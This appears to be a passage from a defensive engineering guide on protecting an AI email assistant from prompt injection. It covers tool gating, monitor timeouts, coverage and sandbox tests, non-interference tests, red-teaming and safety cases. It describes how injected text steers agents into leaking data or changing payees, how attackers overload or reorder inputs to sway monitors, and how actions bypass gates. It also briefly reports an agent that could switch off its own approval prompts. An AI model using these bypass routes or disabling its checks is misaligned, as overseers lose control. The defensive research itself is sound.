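The definition can also be too lenient. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a password and learn whether the guess is right. For any two passwords, the outsider can make a guess that distinguishes them, so an agent still counts as relatively secure even if a hidden instruction tricks it into sending the whole password. Dongol gives a stricter version that rejects this agent, and the fence satisfies that version too.

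Dongol's *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) extends the fence theorem from leaks to unwanted actions, such as an extra payment. The extended theorem still allows a hidden instruction to change the payee on an invoice, because an ordinary invoice naming that payee would have had the same effect. An operator would have to change the plan to fix that weakness, for instance by having the user confirm new payees.

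### Choosing the tools again at every step

A fence removes an agent's tools after untrusted text arrives. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose Risk-Aware Causal Gating, which recomputes at every step which tools the agent can use and withholds risky ones until the agent needs them and is authorised to use them.

Each tool has a risk level and a list of facts that must be true before the agent may use it. The gate searches for a route from the current state to the user's goal, with a penalty for risky steps. Let $F$ be the tools that could come next on that route, $A_t$ the facts that tool $t$ requires as authorisation, and $s$ the facts established so far. The agent can use only the tools in

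$$V=\{t\in F:\ t\text{ is low-risk or }A_t\subseteq s\}.$$

If this leaves nothing to offer, the gate offers a tool that can establish a missing fact, such as one that confirms the recipient. If no trusted tool can do so, the gate withholds all risky tools and asks for help. An agent that only has to summarise an email never receives the sending tool, so an instruction hidden in the email can't make the agent send anything.

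Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 tasks with 100 simulated tools. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before the agent had authorisation. They attacked each of these with three differently worded injections, for 240 trials. In the main test, they replaced the language model with a simple program that obeyed every injection whenever the targeted tool was available, which is the worst case.

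| How the system chose the tools | Risky tools available per step | Unauthorised risky tools per task | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 76.16 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 5.51 | 100% |
| Tools that could run now | 1.51 | 3.11 | 75% |
| Next tool on the shortest route | 0.20 | 0.11 | 25% |
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0% |

(The third column adds up exposures over a task's steps, so it can exceed the number of tools.)

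All five methods completed every task. In a second test, seven language models replaced the program. Each made the attacker's risky call in 25% of trials under the shortest-route method and in none under the new one. Average token use rose by about 17%. But the penalty for risk has to be high enough. At a low setting, the search chose short, risky routes that the gate then blocked, and the agent completed only 89% of the tasks.

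These results mostly confirm that the software worked as designed, since an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. The 25% also reflects how Iyer and Babu built the benchmark, in which 20 of the 80 tasks contained a risky shortcut. They haven't yet tried the method on an independent benchmark such as AgentDojo. When they let injections forge the authorisation facts, the success rate rose from zero to 25%.

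The choice of facts matters just as much. In the benchmark, reading an email can count as approval to delete it. It can also confirm the recipient of a reply, which unlocks the sending tool. So the agent may gain that tool just after reading a stranger's text, when a fence would take it away. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent misuse of a tool after authorisation, so a gate like the email assistant's would still have to check the recipient.

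### When a monitor doesn't answer in time

Any check can time out. If a monitor receives one million requests and its checks time out on 1% of them, the pipeline must either let those 10,000 requests through unchecked or refuse them.

If one request in 1,000 is harmful and timeouts happen at random, the 10,000 include about 10 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. Let $p$ be the harmful share, $H$ the damage from letting a harmful request through, and $R$ the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing is the better default when

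$$pH>(1-p)R,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{H}{R}>\frac{1-p}{p}=999.$$

Sending private mail to a stranger could easily do more damage than delaying 999 emails, so the action gate should refuse. A monitor that checks the tone of replies should let them through, because a rude reply does little harm.

This calculation no longer holds if attackers can cause timeouts, such as by submitting enormous documents. They would make their own requests time out, and a pipeline that let those requests through would fail to monitor the people it most needs to check. If the pipeline instead refused requests that timed out, anyone who could overload the monitor could stop everyone's work. The proofs in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* don't help with this choice because they don't cover availability.

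*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han et al., 2026) applies fail-safe defaults to agents and recommends escalating unknown actions. At five minutes each, 10,000 requests would take a human reviewer about 833 hours, so the pipeline should retry requests that time out before escalating them. If timeouts are random, one retry leaves only about 100 requests, but a conversation that timed out because of its length will probably time out again.

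A restricted mode often avoids the choice between stopping the assistant and letting it act unchecked. While the gate is unavailable, the assistant could keep answering questions from text it already has and save its emails as drafts. If 3% of the 10,000 requests involve sending an email, only 300 emails have to wait. The restricted mode should also block web requests, since a web address can carry private data out.

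For the email assistant, reasonable defaults would be:

| Component that times out | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Action gate | Save the email as a draft | Nobody can take back a sent email |
| Exchange classifier | Try again, then hold the reply for review | A dangerous answer can do lasting harm |
| Tone checker, if the company adds one | Release the reply and check it later | A mistake costs little |
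| Account service | Leave the account unchanged | A timeout is no evidence of misuse |

Timeouts also become more common as a company adds checks. If each request goes through three monitors and each monitor independently times out 1% of the time, about 29,700 requests in a million will lack at least one verdict.

### Why no check can recognise every unsafe program

Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no program can correctly predict, for every agent, whether it will do anything dangerous. A company that replaced all these rules with one such program therefore couldn't rely on it for every agent.

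Franco and Gershenson's argument uses an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. To predict whether the agent is dangerous, a checker has to determine whether the harmless program will finish. A perfect checker could therefore determine this for any program, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. Franco and Gershenson also show that for any proposed checker, someone can build an agent that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted.

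Real computers have limited memory and time, so the question is answerable in principle. It is still PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving such problems.

Like a compiler, a check can still give a firm guarantee if it is allowed to refuse some harmless actions. The action gate compares an address with a short list instead of predicting what a program will do, so it always produces an answer. A sandbox without a network connection goes further by stopping every program inside it from sending data over the network, including programs nobody has analysed.

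Such guarantees cover only the property the rule describes. They also fail if any permitted tool can run arbitrary code with wider access, because the agent can then use it to do what the list was meant to exclude. Permissions that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Dongol's summariser, for example, is secure if it can only read email or only fetch web pages, but it leaks if it can do both.

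### What each check needs to read

Every runtime check needs its own column in the access inventory. A capability monitor needs only the name of each tool the agent requests and the source of each text it reads. In Dongol's model, the monitor decides whether to allow an untrusted read without receiving the text, so nothing in the text can influence that decision. A check that binds approvals to actions can compare two hashes without reading the email.

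Tracking the origin of data requires far more access, because the tracker handles every value it labels, including private mail. The company should build the tracker from ordinary code and give it no network connection of its own. If the tracker used a language model to decide which data to trust, hostile text could manipulate the model into labeling that text as more trustworthy than it is.

Like Amp, GitHub Copilot's agent could loosen its own checks. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* describes a flaw that let it switch off its approval prompts. The facts that unlock tools need the same protection as the policy file, so only the component that asks Dana to confirm a recipient should be able to record her confirmation. Even a well-protected check can't stop requests that bypass it, so engineers also have to measure whether requests reach it.

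## Testing whether the restrictions hold

An engineer can configure every restriction correctly and still leave a way around them, so someone has to test the running system. The tests below start with those that are easiest to run and give the clearest results. The order matters because measuring how well the action gate judges emails is of little use if some emails never reach it.

### Check that every action reaches a monitor

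A gate's log lists the actions the gate checked, but not those that bypassed it. A tester therefore needs a second record from outside the gate. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) presents a tool that takes this record from the operating system's kernel, the core that programs have to go through to open files, start other programs or use the network.

The team listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. An agent can call a tool over the network or on the same machine, but it can also write a file directly, schedule a job for later, or leave a program running after the tool call has ended. They also listed eight arrangements of controls, ranging from none to enforcement in the kernel.

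Before each test, guardscope submits an action that the policy forbids, and continues only if the control refuses it and logs the refusal. Without this check, a control that was still starting up would look like one with gaps. The tool then replays 15 fixed actions without a language model, so that every run is the same, and compares the control's log with the kernel's record. An action counts as "checked" if the control evaluated it, "bypassed" if it took effect without evaluation, and "prevented" if something else stopped it, such as a block on network traffic.

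Toyoda and colleagues ran two agent programs, Pi and OpenClaw. The controls included two gateways between an agent and its tools (agentgateway and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit), Pi's own permission checks, and ActPlane, which enforces rules in the kernel.

| Control | Tool calls over the network (HTTP) | Tool calls on the same machine | Direct network use | Files, processes and credentials |
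|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Checked | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Gateway with a network block | Checked | Bypassed | Prevented | Bypassed |
| The same, with local tools routed through the gateway | Checked | Checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
| Checks inside the agent program | Checked | Checked | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| ActPlane, in the kernel | Bypassed | Bypassed | One of two checked | Checked |

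Even when the team combined a gateway with checks inside the agent program, 8 of the 15 actions took effect without any evaluation. ActPlane checked 7 of those 8 but missed all 7 tool calls. No control covered all 15 actions. The controls in the third and last rows would have done so together, but the team didn't run that combination.

The 15 actions use only 4 of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 come from analyzing the designs. "Checked" means that the control evaluated an action, whether or not its decision was correct.

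*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of Claude Code's auto mode, examined 253 actions in tasks whose scope or risk was deliberately ambiguous. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, only 160 of them reached the classifier, and auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that it should have blocked. The published rates imply that 51 of the missed actions never reached the classifier, partly because edits inside the project folder skip it, so a better classifier could not have caught them. The 81% miss rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were chosen to be ambiguous and another Claude model did most of the labelling.

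For the email assistant, the tester should list every way a message can leave, including drafts, calendar invitations, automatic retries and web requests, then send a numbered test message by each route and match the numbers in the network's records with those in the gate's log. The exchange classifier needs the same test because streamed, retried or cached replies may follow different code from ordinary ones.

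### Attempt every forbidden operation

In the approved table, 63 of the 78 cells are blank, meaning that no access was approved, and a tester can check each one. The tester starts with what the operating system reports about each running process: its account, open files, environment variables and network connections. Any access that the table doesn't list is either a configuration error or a grant that nobody recorded.

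The tester then runs a small program inside each component's sandbox, under the component's own account, to try each forbidden operation. In the exchange classifier's sandbox, for example, the program tries to open a network connection, read the log and suspend a test account.

An attempt at a forbidden operation can fail for reasons unrelated to the sandbox, such as when the program tries to contact a server that is switched off. The tester should therefore first confirm that the same program succeeds outside the sandbox. The tester should also test the permitted operations, because a process that can't do anything would pass every test of the forbidden ones. When a component refuses an operation, the tester should still check that the operation had no effect. Toyoda and colleagues do this by confirming that the kernel recorded no trace of a denied action.

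Restrictions on what a component reads are harder to test than restrictions on what it does, because text can reach the component without being requested. The tester can put a unique string, such as "heron-4471", in a fetched page and search for it in everything the gate receives. This finds direct copies but misses a summary that rewords the page.

### Change only the hidden input

A test for non-interference, the property that hidden data has no effect on an output, can catch such indirect influence. Let $x$ be everything a monitor may read, $h$ something it may not, and $V(x,h)$ its verdict. The monitor satisfies non-interference if, for every $x$, every verdict $v$ and any two hidden values $h$ and $h'$,

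$$P\big(V(x,h)=v\big)=P\big(V(x,h')=v\big).$$

To test the action gate, the tester records a real request and replays it with the same user message and tool call, but with a different web page elsewhere in the pipeline. One page is harmless, and the other contains a claim that the security team has approved the email. If the gate always gives the same answer to the same input, a single changed verdict proves that the page is reaching the gate, perhaps through a shared cache.

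The replay keeps the tool call fixed because the page is allowed to influence the gate by changing what the assistant proposes. If the tester changed the page and reran the assistant, the assistant might propose a different email, and the gate would be right to return a different verdict. *AgentSecBench* (2026) builds this exception into its definition for agents by stating in advance which information flows are permitted.

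Testers also have to confirm that the two versions differ only where they should. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes a check in which researchers replayed an agent's harmless runs with attack text inserted. The resulting prompt exactly matched the one from the real attack in 85–89% of pairs. In the rest, comparing the two original runs would have mixed the effect of the injection with other differences.

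In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) used the same kind of test to find an unintended influence. They ran a benchmark of 400 attacks on agents and changed only Python's hash seed, a number that has nothing to do with security. For one agent, changing the seed changed 59 of the 400 outcomes, while rerunning with the same seed changed none. The seed determined the order in which the benchmark listed the agent's tools, and that order affected which tool the agent chose. In 5,439 comparisons where two seeds produced the same order, the outcome never differed. Once the researchers set the order independently of the seed, changing the seed had no effect on any of the seven agents.

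They also tested seven language models as action gates. When they reordered the evidence, six of the models changed their decision on between 17% and 91% of 98 proposed actions, and the seventh did so on 7%. An attacker who can arrange the evidence could therefore try different orders until the gate allows an action. Code that sorts the evidence before the gate reads it removes that choice. The gate can also judge the evidence in three secret random orders and escalate unless the answers agree. This reduced contradictory decisions from 3–47% of proposals to 0–2%, but left 5–65% undecided, depending on the model.

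### Allow for the model's own variation

A language model may give different verdicts on the same input. Setting its temperature to zero, which is meant to make it choose the most likely word each time, doesn't fully prevent this. *The Great Pretender* (2026) sent the same prompts to two Claude models ten times each at temperature zero. The replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Those figures are for whole replies, so a one-word verdict should vary less.

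The tester therefore runs the original version twice and the changed version once. The disagreement between the two identical runs gives a baseline, and a higher rate of disagreement with the changed version suggests that the hidden input matters. Bounite and Iklassov point out that this comparison can miss a real effect. Suppose the monitor blocks an email with probability 0.5 when the page is harmless and 0.6 when it isn't. The chances that two runs disagree are

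$$\text{same page: }2(0.5)(0.5)=0.5,\qquad \text{different pages: }(0.5)(0.4)+(0.5)(0.6)=0.5.$$

The rates are identical, although the page clearly affects the verdict. The tester has to compare how often each version leads to a block, and needs nearly 400 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small.

Response times need the same comparison. Even thorough testing can find violations but can't prove that there are none, because nobody can try every possible page. *PACE* (2026), a defence for agents that use tools, therefore uses non-interference as a benchmark and doesn't claim to achieve it.

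### Remove one permitted input at a time

The same equipment can show whether a monitor needs an input that the table grants. The tester runs the monitor on a set of labelled cases, removes one input, and runs it again. If misses and false alarms stay about the same, the monitor probably doesn't need that input.

Both misses and false alarms matter, because a change that reduces one can increase the other, as in the version of auto mode that read only tool calls. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) similarly found that adding worked examples to monitors' prompts often reduced misses but substantially raised false alarms. If the monitor produces a score, the tester can adjust the threshold after each removal to restore the original false-alarm rate, then compare the misses.

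Testing each input separately can still mislead, because two inputs may do the same job or work only together. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) shows this with parts of a prompt. A language model with a five-part prompt reviewed alerts from a code scanner and filtered out 47.6% of the false ones. Removing any one of three parts raised the figure to 52.4%, so each of the three seemed to make the results worse. But removing all three together lowered it to 33.3%. Each false alert accounted for 4.8 points, which implies a sample of only 21, but inputs can interact in the same way. Before an engineer withdraws several grants, the tester should test removing them all together.

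Tests with small samples can miss large effects. According to *The Envelope Layer* (2026), a comparison between two separate groups of 20 trials each can reliably detect only differences of at least about 43 percentage points. With 100 trials in each group, that minimum falls to about 19 points.

Running both versions on the same cases works better, because only the cases whose result changes are evidence of a difference between the versions. Suppose removing the user's message makes the exchange classifier miss 10 harmful exchanges it used to catch and catch 2 it used to miss. If the message made no difference, each of the 12 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so this result is reasonable evidence that the classifier needs the message.

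### Attack the whole pipeline

The earlier tests use inputs that the tester chose in advance, but an attacker learns from each refusal and tries something else. The company should therefore pay people to attack the complete pipeline, and also use programs that rewrite failed attacks automatically. It should give the attackers the access table and the gate's rules, since a real attacker may eventually learn both. The attackers should try to trigger the forbidden operations, such as suspending an honest user, as well as produce harmful replies.

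Such tests are rare for access controls. Toyoda and colleagues found only one published adaptive test of a monitor that enforces a written policy. That test used a single attack template against Progent, the system of rules for tool calls, which withstood the attack.

The attackers also need time. Cunningham and colleagues report that in human testing of Anthropic's two-stage exchange classifiers, high-risk vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find. An afternoon of testing would probably have found none, so the system would have looked secure.

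A broken pipeline can look secure. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the server rejected every request because of a formatting error, and the benchmark counted no successful attacks. The tester should record such runs as "not measured". A defence can also reduce successful attacks by stopping the agent from working. For one agent, in 69% of the attacks that a defence stopped, the agent called no tools, so the tester also has to count completed tasks.

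Any change to a model, threshold or permission can invalidate earlier test results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends putting injection tests in continuous integration, the automatic checks that run whenever engineers change a system. The coverage, access and hidden-input tests are also cheap enough to run on every change. Human attackers cost far more, so a company might bring them back only for a new model or a wider permission, and test smaller changes with their recorded attacks.

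### What the sample sizes support

A test that finds no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If each independent trial fails with probability $u$, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-u)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound:

$$u=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If failures do occur, the tester can use a Wilson interval, which works well for small samples. For an observed share $\hat p$ and $z=1.96$, it runs between

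$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

| Result | What it supports at 95% |
|---|---|
| No changed verdict in 1,000 pairs | A rate of at most about 0.3% |
| No leak in TACIT's 131 trials | A rate of at most about 2.3% |
| 9 misses in auto mode's 52 real cases | A rate between about 9% and 30% |

A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 changed verdicts in a million requests. The first two bounds also assume independent trials, but trials often aren't independent. TACIT's trials reused ten injections across twelve tasks. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts without a success in its test of auto mode, but according to Anthropic, these were 72 scenarios run ten times each. The upper bound would be 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but 4.1% if the ten runs of a scenario always gave the same result, because only the 72 scenarios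 would then count.

These bounds apply only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. They don't cover new attacks, because an attacker looks for the cases that fail. Suppose a classifier fails only when a prompt contains one odd phrase that appears once in a billion ordinary prompts. A thousand random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who discovers the phrase can use it every time. The Trajectory Labs test used attacks optimised against an older Claude model, so its result doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by adapting to the models under test.

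In Bounite and Iklassov's benchmark, attacks on one agent succeeded 38.1% of the time when the tools were in random order and 48.2% when the attacker's tool was always listed first. More random trials would have measured the 38.1% more precisely, but they would not have shown what an attacker who controlled the order could achieve.

### The evidence a reviewer should require

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into evidence, claims that are either true or false, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims.

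Suppose the company claims that its exchange classifier can't send a conversation to an outsider. It argues that data could leave only through the network, a shared file or the verdict, that the sandbox closes the first two, and that a verdict carries about six bits. Its evidence is a set of failed connection attempts, a list of the process's open files, and the code that checks verdicts. A reviewer who reads the written argument can see that it omits response times and the combined capacity of many verdicts, which a set of passed tests alone wouldn't have revealed.

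For the email assistant, a reviewer could require the following:

| Claim | Evidence to require | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Every outgoing email passes the gate | Network records matched with the gate's decisions, and a list of untested routes | The gate's own log |
| A component has only its approved access | The running process's permissions, and failed attempts at each forbidden operation that succeed outside the sandbox | The configuration file |
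| A hidden input doesn't affect a verdict | A diagram of where the data goes, the number of matched pairs, and the disagreement between identical runs | An accuracy score |
| A monitor needs a permitted input | Misses and false alarms with and without it, on the same cases | The view that more context helps |
| The pipeline resists attack | The attackers' hours, knowledge and successes, with failed runs counted separately | No successes on a fixed set of attacks |

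Each piece of evidence should identify the exact system the tester examined, including the model version, the thresholds and a hash of the permission file. guardscope records the exact version of every program in a run so that an outsider can repeat the run.

Lee and colleagues explain why this evidence goes out of date sooner than it would for an aircraft or a railway. Engineers in those fields can settle on a design, certify it and rely on the result until they change the design. A company that uses another firm's model may not control when the model changes, or even know that it has. If the email assistant's company buys its exchange classifier as a hosted service, it can replay a fixed set of conversations every night and compare the verdicts with the previous night's. If far more verdicts change than the model's usual variation would explain, the company should treat the old test results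 as out of date and run the tests again.
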